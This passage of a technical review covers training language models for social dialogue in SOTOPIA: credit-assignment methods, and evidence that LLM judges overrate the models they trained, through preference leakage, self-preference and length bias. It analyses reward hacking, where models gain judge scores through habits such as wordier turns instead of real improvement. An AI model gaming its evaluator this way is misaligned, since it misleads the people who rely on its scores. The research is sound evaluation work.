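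The sales pitch about costs was useless, and the remark about nine o'clock came after Mia had agreed, but filtered finetuning trains the model on all five utterances equally. In another attempt, Sam might make the sales pitch twice, and a more agreeable Mia might say "Oh, all right." That dialogue could also earn a 9, although it contains nothing worth copying. The score comes at the end, and working out which actions earned it is known in reinforcement learning as the credit assignment problem.

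Averaging over many episodes solves part of the problem. If sales pitches make no difference, they will be about as common in the kept episodes as in the discarded ones, so a model that trains on its own episodes shouldn't learn to make more of them. But when a filter keeps two episodes out of ten, chance has a large effect. If Sam makes the pitch in five of the ten attempts and it has no effect, there is a 22% chance that both kept episodes contain it and a 22% chance that neither does. Over 100 tasks, these chance differences roughly cancel out for a general habit such as mentioning money, but not for an argument that fits only one task. Behaviour cloning lacks even this protection, because the small model copies GPT-4's useless turns along with its good ones.

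### Replaying the dialogue from the faulty turn

Segment-level direct preference optimisation (SDPO), which Ma and colleagues published in January 2025, trains a model on a better and a worse continuation of the same conversation. It uses the replays from their finetuning experiment, in which the model retries a low-scoring conversation five times from the turn that GPT-4o considers faulty. If the best replay scores higher than the original, GPT-4o marks the segment of the replay that made the difference, leaving out pleasantries. SDPO pairs this segment with one of the same length from the original.

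Suppose Sam had answered Mia's first refusal with repeated sales pitches and scored a 3. GPT-4o might pick the first pitch as the faulty turn, and in one of the replays Sam might ask what is keeping her at home. The better segment would contain his question, her answer about the cats and his offer, while the worse one would contain a pitch, a refusal and another pitch. Nearly 90% of the segments GPT-4o chose were three turns long, which probably means two utterances by the model with the partner's reply in between.

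The loss for one pair is

The loss is L = −log σ( β Σ [ log(π(y⁺ | h⁺) / π₀(y⁺ | h⁺)) − log(π(y⁻ | h⁻) / π₀(y⁻ | h⁻)) ] ), where the sum is over the model's turns in the segments.

Here y⁺ and y⁻ are the model's utterances in the better and worse segments, h⁺ and h⁻ are the histories before them, and π₀ is the model before this training. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and β, which Ma and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how much the loss changes as the model changes. At the start, π equals π₀, so the sum is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes each of two better utterances twice as likely and each of two worse ones half as likely, the sum is 2.77 and the loss falls to 0.56. Unlike filtered finetuning, training with this loss gives the model examples of what to avoid.

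The segments need equal lengths because of a constant in the derivation. The method assumes that each utterance has a hidden reward, and that the probability of preferring one segment is σ of the difference between the total rewards. For the best possible policy, the reward of saying y after history h is

r(h, y) = β log(d(h, y) / d₀(h, y)) + β log Z

where d and d₀ are how often the best policy and the original model reach that history and say y. Z is the number that makes all the frequencies add up to 1, and nobody can compute it, because that would require a sum over every possible conversation. If the better segment has m turns and the worse one has n, the difference in total reward contains (m − n) β log Z. This term disappears when m = n.

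The rest of the derivation is less tidy than Ma and colleagues suggest. The frequency d depends on everything the model said before a turn, so a strict substitution would count the early turns of a segment more than once, but the published loss counts each turn once. Their experiments still support using segments of equal length. With three turns on each side, the model averaged a goal score of 8.40 in conversations with itself. With one worse turn against three better ones, it averaged 7.77, slightly below the 7.81 it started with. When the worse segment was longer, training collapsed and the model could no longer hold a conversation. The constant Z doesn't obviously explain why training collapsed only in that case. A simpler reason may be that training then lowered the probability of more text than it raised, and there is no limit to how unlikely a reply can become.

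The table compares the goal scores of SDPO with those of methods that use single turns or whole episodes. All of them started from the same behaviour-cloned Llama-3.1-8B.

| Further training | What it compares | With itself | With GPT-4o | With GPT-4o, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.81 | 7.53 | 5.71 |
| DPO | Single turns | 7.95 | 7.80 | 6.37 |
| ETO | Whole episodes | 8.29 | 8.02 | 6.47 |
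| DMPO | Whole episodes | 8.28 | 8.00 | 5.90 |
| SDPO | Segments | 8.56 | 8.13 | 6.69 |

Most of the improvement comes from contrasting good behaviour with bad over several turns, which ETO and DMPO also do. With GPT-4o as the partner, SDPO leads ETO by only 0.11 points on the full set, and each figure comes from a single test. SDPO also came first when Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with a Mistral model, so the lead is probably real but small. Gong, Xu and colleagues later trained Qwen3.5-4B with supervised finetuning and then SDPO, and tested it with a different judge. Its score rose from 4.33 to 5.28 on the full set but only from 3.46 to 3.54 on the hard tasks.

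Two side results count against the third premise, because they show that a dialogue's score is a poor guide to how much a model will learn from it. In ETO, the model produced its better episodes by starting each task afresh. These episodes scored higher than SDPO's replays, but training on them produced a slightly weaker model. Replays produced by GPT-4-turbo also scored higher than the model's own, and the model trained on them again did worse (8.11 against 8.42 in conversations with itself).

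It is also unclear how often GPT-4o found the right turn. Three of the researchers checked 40 pairs and, on average, judged about 27 of the choices correct, 11 ambiguous and 2 wrong. They called choices ambiguous mostly because they could tell that a choice was reasonable but not whether it was the best one. The paper's appendix lists 1,202 located errors and 1,019 finished pairs, so about 85% of the attempts seem to have produced an improvement. Chance alone could produce nearly the same rate. If the chosen turn made no difference, the original and its five replays would all be equally likely to score highest, and the best replay would beat the original five times out of six, or about 83% of the time, ignoring ties. The originals also had low scores, which made them easier to beat. Some of the better segments are therefore probably ones in which the partner happened to give way, and replaying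 from a random turn would show how many improvements arise this way.

### Having a judge rate each utterance

Yu and colleagues took a cheaper approach with SOTOPIA-RL in August 2025. GPT-4o reads a finished episode and rates how much each utterance contributed to the goal, from 0 for no impact to 3 for a significant impact. After conversion to a weight between 0 and 1, the reward for an utterance is

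reward = goal score × weight

A vital utterance therefore gets a 9 if its episode scored 9 and a 2 if its episode scored 2. Yu and colleagues call this direct attribution and compared it with three alternatives. Uniform attribution gives every utterance the full goal score. Singular attribution gives the full score to the most important utterance and nothing to the rest. Scaled attribution divides the score among the utterances in proportion to their weights.

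The table applies all four to Sam's successful episode, with invented weights. The last row gives the real goal scores on the hard tasks after reinforcement learning with each kind of reward. Each run started from the behaviour-cloned model, which scored 6.76.

| Sam's utterance | Weight | Uniform | Singular | Scaled | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | 1/3 | 9 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Sales pitch | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
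| Question about what keeps her at home | 2/3 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Offer to have the cats fed | 1 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Pick-up time | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Goal score after training** | | 5.61 | 6.64 | 6.74 | 7.21 |

Uniform attribution, which credits every utterance equally, lowered the model's score by more than a point, which suggests that rewarding useless turns does harm. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because the paper's appendix defines uniform attribution as the goal score divided by the number of utterances, which would also penalise long conversations. Singular and scaled attribution left the score about the same. Only direct attribution helped, perhaps because it can reward both Sam's question and his offer without splitting the credit between them.

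The reward in the final method covers relationship and knowledge as well as the goal. GPT-4o rates each utterance's contribution to all three dimensions, and the reward is the average of the three results, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. With this reward, the goal score rose to 7.81. Yu and colleagues argue that friendly or curious utterances indirectly help achieve goals, and that averaging three ratings reduces noise.

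These labels can be assigned only after a dialogue ends, but reinforcement learning needs a reward as soon as the model writes an utterance. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, also based on Qwen2.5-7B, to predict each label from the conversation up to that utterance. Reinforcement learning then works one turn at a time. The model writes 16 possible replies at the same point in a dialogue, the reward model scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. Partners don't have to answer any of these replies, so training takes fairly little compute. The three training stages took about 213 GPU-hours in total, 192 of them for reinforcement learning.

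GPT-4o needed to see the rest of the dialogue when rating each utterance, because an utterance's value may only become clear later. Sam's question, for example, looks like small talk until Mia mentions her cats. When GPT-4o rated utterances without seeing what came next, the model trained on those ratings scored 6.69, slightly below the behaviour-cloned one.

But scoring utterances in hindsight also rewards luck. GPT-4o's instructions define effective utterances as "those that lead to a positive response from the other agent." If an agreeable Mia accepts the second sales pitch, that pitch counts as effective and may get the full 9. Results with other partners suggest this is a problem when the reward covers only the goal. Yu and colleagues tested their models with five partners. The model trained on the goal alone scored below the behaviour-cloned one with two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B.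 The model trained on three dimensions beat the behaviour-cloned one with all five, by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

To check the labels, Yu and colleagues had four people rate the utterances in 20 episodes. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.64 to 0.77, and the people's ratings correlated with each other's at 0.72 to 0.93. GPT-4o's ratings therefore mark roughly the same turning points as people's do. This agreement doesn't show that those utterances changed the outcome, because a person reading about the agreeable Mia could also conclude that the pitch persuaded her.

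Other results cast doubt on whether accurate credit for the goal explains the improvement. Rewarding only the relationship gave a goal score of 7.24, as good as the 7.21 from rewarding only the goal. Even rewarding only believability gave 6.93. Doubling the weight of any one of the three dimensions lowered the score from 7.81 to between 7.05 and 7.41. That is a surprisingly large drop for such a small change, so the 7.81 may be partly due to a lucky training run.

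Yu and colleagues also tested the reward models by using each to select the best of several replies from the behaviour-cloned model. The three-dimension reward model gave a goal score of 6.85, hardly better than the 6.76 without selection. The reward model based on scaled attribution gave 7.20, although it had not helped in training. If the three-dimension labels identified the best utterances, the three-dimension reward model should have given the higher score. Reinforcement learning may instead have changed the model's general style, since the trained model wrote much longer turns.

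### Trying out an utterance in simulation

Researchers can also test whether an utterance matters by having the model say something else and comparing the resulting goal scores, but these scores are noisy. Suppose goal scores from the same point in a conversation have a standard deviation of 2 points, and Sam's question raises the score by 1 point on average. With n continuations after the question and n after an alternative, the standard error of the difference is 2√(2/n). For a 1-point difference to be twice the standard error, n must be 32, which means 64 simulated continuations to assess one utterance. A method that trains on thousands of utterances can use far fewer continuations for each because the errors average out, but many of its individual judgments will be wrong.

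Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, scored each utterance using one simulated continuation. Their method, ToMA, is similar to *SOTOPIA-π* but filters utterances instead of whole episodes. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others think and feel. Early in a conversation, the model writes two descriptions of the characters' mental states and two possible utterances for each description. For example, it might write that Mia seems worried about something at home and then have Sam ask about it. ToMA then simulates up to four more turns after each of the four utterances, and a judge gives both characters a goal score. ToMA keeps every utterance for which the two scores average at least 9, or the best one if none does. The model then learns to write the kept utterances and the mental-state descriptions that led to them.

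Averaging both scores helps avoid rewarding pressure, since the average would fall if Mia were unhappy, but it doesn't protect against luck. The threshold of 9 also favours easy tasks, although the fallback ensures that hard ones contribute something.

The goal scores below are for models talking to copies of themselves, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Each cell gives the score on the full set, then the score on the hard tasks.

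| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.26 / 5.26 | 6.11 / 4.22 |
| Untrained, but told to describe mental states first | 7.30 / 5.86 | 6.67 / 4.80 |
| Trained on the selected utterances only | 7.43 / 5.70 | 6.88 / 4.85 |
| Trained on the selected mental states and utterances | 7.67 / 6.32 | 7.48 / 5.68 |

For the Qwen model, training on the selected utterances alone raised the score by 0.17 points on the full set, not much more than the variation of about 0.13 that Hwang and colleagues found between repeated runs. The mental states seem to have contributed at least as much to the improvement as the selection. Comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen candidates would have separated the effect of the lookahead from that of practising the format. Simulating more turns did not consistently raise the score. With a 3-billion-parameter model on the hard tasks,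 the average of three dimensions was 4.01 with four simulated turns, 4.24 with six and 4.06 with eight.

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, spent far more on simulation. They used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among the players. In SAVOIR the players are one character's utterances. For any subset S of them, the researchers rebuild the conversation with only those utterances and the partner's replies to them, have two models continue it to the end, and let a judge score the result. The average score is v(S). The credit for utterance i is

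φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], summed over all subsets S that leave out i.

Here n is the number of utterances and |S| is the number in the subset S. The fractions weight the subsets so that φᵢ is the average amount utterance i adds to the score across all possible orders of adding the utterances.

This example covers only Sam's question and his offer to have the cats fed, and counts only the goal score. If v is 4 with neither utterance, 6 with the question, 5 with the offer and 9 with both, the question gets ½(6 − 4) + ½(9 − 5) = 3 points and the offer gets 2. The question gets more because it makes a solution easier to reach, the kind of contribution Feng and colleagues want to reward.

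But SAVOIR's way of rebuilding conversations can reverse this result. It keeps the partner's original replies in the history, so the version with only the offer includes Mia's agreement to come and would score about 9 instead of 5. The question would then get ½(6 − 4) + ½(9 − 9) = 1 point and the offer would get 4. An agreeable partner causes the same problem here as in SOTOPIA-RL, because Mia's "yes" is kept with whatever Sam said just before she agreed.

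Labeling an episode with five utterances takes 64 simulated dialogues, because the utterances have 32 subsets and each subset gets two continuations. Ten utterances have 1,024 subsets, so Feng and colleagues use at most 200 subsets, mostly very small or very large ones, and estimate the credits by weighted linear regression. They then train a reward model and use reinforcement learning, much as Yu and colleagues did.

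The extra simulation has brought no clear gain so far. SAVOIR's 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.18 on the hard tasks with GPT-4o as the partner. Feng and colleagues list 6.68 for SOTOPIA-RL, but Yu and colleagues reported 7.17 in their own paper. Feng and colleagues may also have miscopied SOTOPIA-RL's scores on the full set. They give a self-play goal score of 7.80 and an overall score of 3.55, exactly what Yu and colleagues reported for their behaviour-cloned model. For SOTOPIA-RL, Yu and colleagues reported a goal score of 8.57 with the behaviour-cloned model as the partner, which is higher than SAVOIR's 8.43 in self-play.

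TACT, which Gong, Xu and colleagues published in September 2026, simulates only one reply ahead. When the small model writes an utterance, a larger one suggests a shorter version and a version with a different strategy. The partner replies once to each of the three. TACT measures, without a judge, how much each exchange raises the probability that the small model gives to the text of its own goal. If Mia says she'll come, the words "convince Mia to join the trip" should become more likely. Among the suggestions that pass some minimum conditions, TACT selects the one with the largest rise per token (a token is a word or part of a word). The larger model then gives the small model feedback on every token of the original utterance, with the selected version in the larger model's context.

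Gong, Xu and colleagues call the measure a proxy and say it does not show what caused the outcome. A vague promise from Mia could raise the probability as much as a firm one. Their tests also give the measure only weak support. The full method averaged 5.61 on all tasks, compared with 5.09 when they ranked the eligible suggestions by the rise in probability alone and 5.05 when they picked among them at random. The gap was larger on the hard tasks (4.04 against 3.60), but there are only 70 of those. The versions also received different amounts of training, so these comparisons are only a rough guide.

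### Tracking progress during the conversation

Another way to assign credit is to estimate how well a conversation is going before and after each utterance. If the estimate for Sam rises from 4 to 6 when he asks his question and Mia answers, the question gets 2 points of credit.

Jiang and colleagues train a model to make these estimates. In their method, OMAR, one model plays every character, and GPT-5 scores only the finished conversation, on all seven dimensions. A second model, the critic, learns to predict that final reward from the conversation so far. OMAR computes the credit for each turn from the change in the critic's prediction over that turn and the changes over later turns. It then repeats the calculation within the turn to credit individual tokens. These two steps give more stable estimates than treating the whole conversation as one long text.

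The critic can average out luck because it learns from many conversations. If a sales pitch works on one Mia and fails on most others, the critic's predictions after a pitch should stay low. But if nearly all the simulated partners are easily persuaded, the critic can still credit the speaker with being persuasive, and in OMAR the partners are all copies of the same model. The characters also speak simultaneously on each turn to save computing time, so Sam could not react to the news about the cats until the next turn.

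In 100 conversations with the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, OMAR's model scored higher than SOTOPIA-RL's on every dimension that Jiang and colleagues report. But OMAR had an advantage, because a version of GPT-5 judged both this test and OMAR's training, whereas SOTOPIA-RL had trained on GPT-4o's ratings.

*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to estimate progress instead of training a critic. The model first writes a strategy for the turn ("find out what is stopping Mia") and then an utterance. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rates progress towards the goal from 0 to 10 before and after the utterance. The reward depends on the fraction of the remaining distance that the utterance covers, so going from 4 to 7 gets the same reward as going from 8 to 9.

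This has the weakness that hurt SOTOPIA-RL's labels without hindsight. Sam's question brings him no visible progress until Mia answers it. Wang, Chong and colleagues reduce the problem by generating several versions of each utterance and comparing their scores. If the scores vary a lot, the utterance is rewarded for progress. If they hardly vary, the differences are probably noise in the judge, so the utterance is rewarded for following the strategy instead. A question that fits Sam's strategy can therefore get a reward before Mia answers it. The strategy gets a separate reward, based partly on the judge's prediction of where it will lead.

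With GPT-4o as the partner, the trained model averaged 8.78 on the full set and 7.65 on the hard tasks. Behaviour cloning alone reached 8.27 and 7.11, and reinforcement learning with only the progress reward reached 8.56 and 7.23. In a separate comparison, removing the reward for following the strategy lowered the score from 7.63 to 7.50, so switching between rewards contributes little by itself. Removing the judge's prediction of where a strategy will lead had a larger effect, lowering the score to 7.20. This fits the importance of hindsight in SOTOPIA-RL, since a good prediction can partly replace hindsight.

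### Judges and simulation costs

All of these methods except TACT depend on a judge's scores during training, and some depend on a judge for more than *SOTOPIA-π* did.

| Method | What it takes from a judge | Extra simulation |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO | Scores for originals and replays, the faulty turn and the segment to copy | Five replays per failed episode |
| SOTOPIA-RL | Episode scores and a rating of every utterance on three dimensions | None for the labels |
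| ToMA | Goal scores for both characters after each lookahead | Four short continuations per starting point |
| SAVOIR | A score for every simulated ending | Up to 400 continuations per episode |
| OMAR | Final scores on seven dimensions | None beyond the training conversations |
| Utterance-level goal rewarding | Ratings of progress, strategy and how well the utterance follows it | None, but many more judge calls |
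| TACT | Nothing during training | Up to three partner replies per utterance |

Simulation still requires a judge to score the simulated endings, but scoring a result is easier than guessing which utterance mattered. Researchers could therefore use a small amount of simulation to check labels made without it. Running 64 continuations for each utterance in 20 ten-utterance episodes would require 12,800 simulated dialogues, about 13 times as many as one round of data collection in *SOTOPIA-π*. If replacing the utterances that GPT-4o rates as vital made no difference to the outcome, SOTOPIA-RL's gains would need another explanation.

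## How the judge comes to overrate the models it selected for

The goal score may also rise because the model has learned habits that its judge overrates. If so, training should widen the judge-human gap, which is the judge's average goal score minus the average that human raters give the same episodes.

### The gap in the founding experiment

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 and people rate the same 28 hard episodes for each model. The raters did not know which character the tested model was playing. Each gap below is GPT-4's average score minus the human average, and the correlation is between GPT-4's goal scores and the human raters' goal scores.

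| Model | Goal gap | Goal correlation | Relationship gap | Believability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 3.00 |
| SR | 0.64 | 0.86 | −0.10 | 2.07 |
| BC | 1.27 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 1.65 |
| BC, then SR | 1.42 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 1.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.13 | – | 0.06 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 1.82 |

GPT-4 gave every model a higher goal score than people did, but the gap was almost four times as large for the final model as for the untrained one. GPT-4's score rose by 2.46 points from the untrained model to the final one and the human score by 1.40, so people did not see about two fifths of the improvement GPT-4 measured. The gap can also change which model comes out ahead. GPT-4 scored the behaviour-cloned model 0.61 points above GPT-3.5, while people scored it 0.53 points below.

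The correlation was lowest for the final model, so GPT-4 may also be worse at telling that model's good episodes from its bad ones. This matters for another round of self-reinforcement, because the filter would have to rank these episodes.

Twenty-eight episodes are too few to establish much about any single model. If judge and human scores both have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, which fits the paper's significance tests, each gap is uncertain by 0.5 to 0.9 points either way. The gap's growth from 0.36 to 1.42 could then be anything from zero to about two points. The correlation of 0.58 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.78, which includes the untrained model's 0.76.

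Pooling the models gives a firmer result. The average gap is 1.35 for the two models that learned from GPT-4's dialogues and 0.44 for the other four. Under the same assumption, the difference of 0.9 has an interval of about 0.3 to 1.5. The grouping is after the fact but obvious, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Three explanations

Suppose the judge's score for an episode is

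J = Q + b·t + e

The judge's score is Q + b·t + e. Q is the score careful people would give, and t is how strongly the text shows some trait, such as long turns or effusive thanks. The judge adds b points for each unit of the trait, and e is random error. If training increases the trait by Δt, the gap between the judge's score and the human score grows by b·Δt.

The filter itself could increase the trait, as it did with the emoji in the RAFT experiment. Episodes with a high J also tend to have a high e by chance, but the model can't learn random error, so that part of the error weakens the filter without causing the judge to overrate the next model.

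The trait could also be resemblance to the judge's own writing. Behaviour cloning on GPT-4's dialogues would then pass on the trait even without a filter. Or the judge could give higher scores for a surface trait such as length or politeness, whoever the writer is. These explanations overlap, since filtering can train a model to write longer turns, and GPT-4's turns may also be long.

The behaviour-cloned model's gap is about twice the self-reinforced model's (1.27 against 0.64), although this difference alone could be due to chance. GPT-4 selected the training data for both models, but it also wrote the data for behaviour cloning. If the filter were the main cause, self-reinforcement should have produced the larger gap, because its filter was stricter. The result fits better with the behaviour-cloned model having copied something from GPT-4's text.

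Resemblance to GPT-4's writing can't fully explain the small model's larger gap, though, because GPT-4's own gap was only 0.64. The small model may have copied GPT-4's manner better than its substance. When GPT-4 plays Sam, a warm and well-organised proposal probably tends to come with a real solution to Mia's problem, so a judge that treats the manner as a sign of success will usually be right. The small model may write the same kind of proposal without solving her problem, which would explain both its larger gap and its lower correlation.

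The other two gaps in the table also suggest that GPT-4 overrated something specific to goals, rather than having a general bias toward its own style. A general bias should have inflated the trained models' scores on every dimension, but the relationship gap disappeared with training and the believability gap shrank. The believability result is weak evidence because GPT-4 gave nearly every model about 9 out of 10, which left little room for higher scores, but relationship scores had plenty of room to rise. On goals, GPT-4 may, for instance, have counted friendly closing words as an agreement.

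Wang and colleagues don't report how long the models' turns were, so their data can't test the effect of length.

### When the judge also wrote the training data

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the resemblance explanation in *Preference Leakage*. Preference leakage occurs when a judge overrates a model because the model learned from data produced by a generator related to the judge. Li and colleagues count the generator and judge as related if they are the same model, if one was developed from the other or its outputs, or if both belong to the same family. *SOTOPIA-π* used the same version of GPT-4 as expert and judge, which is the closest of these relations.

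In the experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues then finetuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training, because that training might already have included another model's text. The finetuned models, called students, answered questions from two standard test sets, and the three large models judged which of two students had answered better.

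Let W(i, i) be the share of comparisons that student i wins when its own teacher is the judge, W(i, j) its share when the other student's teacher is the judge, and A the average of the two. The student's advantage is

(W(i, i) − A) / A

and the preference leakage score is the average advantage of the two students. If each student wins 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other's, the score is 24%.

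That is almost exactly what happened with the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, whose preference leakage scores were 23.6% for Mistral and 27.9% for Qwen. For Llama and Gemini, the scores were 16.4% and 21.9%. This bias is common but not universal. The GPT-4o and Llama pair showed practically none (−0.1% and 1.7%), perhaps because those two judges have similar preferences.

For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, Li and colleagues also varied how closely the generator and the judge were related.

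| Relation between generator and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Several of the other results count against the method in *SOTOPIA-π*. Supervised finetuning produced far more leakage than direct preference optimisation (23.6% against 5.2%). The smallest student model showed the most bias. Li and colleagues suggest that small models may learn only the features that recur most often, such as formatting, which fits the idea of a student that copies manner without substance. The bias was also larger for subjective questions than for mathematics, and whether Sam handled Mia well is a highly subjective question.

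The judges favoured their own students without reliably recognising them. When Li and colleagues asked each judge whether its own student had written an answer, the judges were right only 41% to 53% of the time. The answers did carry traces of the teacher, since a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of the three teachers a student had learned from 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%.

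The preference leakage score is limited because it compares judges with each other and not with people. If GPT-4o and Gemini reward different qualities in an answer, and each student has learned the qualities its teacher rewards, both judges may be applying a reasonable standard. The experiment also used answers to single questions, not conversations. It shows that a student can learn its teacher's preferences and score higher because of them, but not how many points this added in SOTOPIA.

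### Whether newer judges favour their own writing

Researchers still disagree about how much judges prefer their own text. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies confused bias with quality. A model that always writes better answers than a much weaker opponent will correctly prefer its own every time.

One way around this is to hold the answer fixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, compared how a judge and outside judges ranked the judge's own answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, and judges favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount. Hiding the models' names made almost no difference, and the bias was about 8% smaller when the judges could see which model had written each answer.

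Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, got the opposite result. Their judges rated selections instead of generated text, so writing style could not influence the scores. When they controlled for quality and the judges' severity, they found that under blind conditions the judges' preference for their own selections disappeared and even reversed slightly. But judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

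The two results are compatible if judges prefer their own output mainly because of features of the text. They would then favour their own medical answers but not their own selections, which have no style. SOTOPIA episodes are closer to the medical case because they consist entirely of generated text.

Recent evidence on length is more limited. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own outputs more as those outputs got longer, on one health benchmark and one programming benchmark, possibly because long answers are harder to check. This doesn't establish that judges reward length in general. But judges' preference for long answers was a serious enough problem in the past that AlpacaEval, one of the test sets Li and colleagues used, has a second version designed to reduce the effect of length on the results.

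### SOTOPIA-RL's defence

Reinforcement learning is more likely to exploit a judge's weaknesses than a single round of filtering is, because the model keeps adjusting to the reward. But Yu and colleagues argue that SOTOPIA-RL's gains did not come from reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it is supposed to measure. As evidence, they report that the model beat the behaviour-cloned one with five different partners and under five different judges, that people also scored it higher than earlier models, and that the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and people's rose during the process.

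The strongest of these arguments comes from changing the judge. On the hard tasks, the model's gain over behaviour cloning was 1.05 points when the judge was GPT-4o, which had supplied the training labels. The gain was 1.49 with GPT-4 as judge, 1.29 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.92 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.86 with Qwen2.5-72B. If the model had only learned GPT-4o's quirks, the gain should have been by far the largest with GPT-4o as judge, but it was larger with GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The evidence from changing the dialogue partner is less consistent, since the gain was only 0.17 with Claude as the partner.

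The human ratings support the defence less well. In this table, the judge is GPT-4o, and the goal-only model is the version of SOTOPIA-RL rewarded only for the goal.

| Model | Judge | People | Gap | Correlation | Words per utterance | Turns per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SOTOPIA-π* method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.67 | 35.5 | 10.8 |
| Goal-only reward | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.75 | 51.8 | 19.4 |
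| SOTOPIA-RL | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.87 | 76.5 | 19.6 |

GPT-4o's scores show a gain of 0.97 points over the *SOTOPIA-π* method, while human scores show a gain of 0.48. Nearly all of this difference comes from the last step, when Yu and colleagues added relationship and knowledge to the reward. GPT-4o's score rose by 0.60 in that step and the human score by 0.09. Scores from the other four judges also rose much more than the human score, by 0.56 to 0.90. The five judges may agree because they share a weakness, in which case changing the judge would not reveal it.

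The human sample is again too small to show whether GPT-4o overstates the gain. Four raters from the team's own pool scored 28 conversations per model, two raters to each conversation, without knowing which model was which. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a difference between two models is uncertain by about 1.3 points either way. The gain of 0.48 in human scores is therefore consistent with no improvement, and also with the gain of 0.97 in GPT-4o's scores. The gaps between human and GPT-4o scores are also rough because GPT-4o's averages match its results on the full hard set, not on the 28 conversations that people read.

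The rise in correlation from 0.67 to 0.87 is suggestive but could be due to chance (p is about 0.08 with 28 conversations per model). Even if the rise is real, it doesn't rule out that the judge overrates the models it selected for, because a correlation doesn't measure whether scores are too high.

### Longer turns

SOTOPIA-RL's utterances were more than twice as long as those of the *SOTOPIA-π* method, and its conversations had almost twice as many turns. If the model took half the turns, it wrote about 750 words per conversation instead of about 190. Yu and colleagues present these figures as a good sign because they were worried about models collapsing into short, formulaic replies. The figures rule that out, but a reward can also push a model to say too much. People who saw Sam answer a one-line refusal with a 77-word speech might not consider the extra length an improvement.

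Gong, Xu and colleagues found the same wordiness in a different setting. The published SOTOPIA-RL model averaged 1,104 tokens per episode, compared with 281 for their own model and 300 for the untrained Qwen3.5-4B. The untrained model is the fairer comparison because their own model's training favours brevity, although SOTOPIA-RL is built on an older base model.

Longer turns may be justified, since explaining an offer properly can take more words than repeating a demand. The goal-only model wrote 46% more per utterance than the *SOTOPIA-π* method, and people and GPT-4o agreed almost exactly on how much it had improved (0.39 and 0.37 points). The next step is suspicious because utterances grew by another 48% and people saw hardly any benefit.

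Filtered finetuning did not have this effect. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the behaviour-cloned model averaged 37.2 words per utterance, and the version with added self-reinforcement averaged 35.5. If Mistral-7B behaved like their Qwen model, length probably doesn't explain any growth in the gap during self-reinforcement. Not all judges reward length, either. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the judge, telling the untrained Qwen3.5-4B to be concise raised its goal score.

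A simple test would be to rewrite the conversations, as Li and colleagues did with their students' answers. Another model could cut each of SOTOPIA-RL's utterances to 35 words without changing any offer or request, and GPT-4o could score the shorter version. If the score fell by half a point even though the two characters still reached the same agreement, length or style would account for that half point.

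### Using a different judge

The simplest remedy is to evaluate a model with a judge that had no part in its training. This removes any advantage that depends on one judge's quirks. It works best if the new judge comes from a different model family, but studies disagree on how much bias remains when it comes from the same one. Li and colleagues measured much less leakage between models in the same family than with the same model, while *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that judges favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own.

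Many researchers still don't take this precaution. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model called DITTO with a judge's written criticism as well as its scores. It used GPT-5-nano as the judge for both training and testing on SOTOPIA. On a hard set of scenarios, DITTO scored 0.470 out of 1, while the far larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.300. The improvement may be real, but a judge that overrates the model it helped train could also produce a gap this large.

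The same test offers some support for SOTOPIA-RL, which scored 0.312 with GPT-5-nano as the judge, slightly higher than GPT-5.4. GPT-5-nano had no part in SOTOPIA-RL's training, although it belongs to the same family as GPT-4o.

Evaluating with a separate judge can reveal that the training judge overrates the model, but it cannot prevent this, because the training judge's scores still determine which dialogues the model learns from. Preventing it would require changing the training signal, for example by using different judges in successive rounds, so that the model has less time to adapt to any one of them.

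### Using several judges

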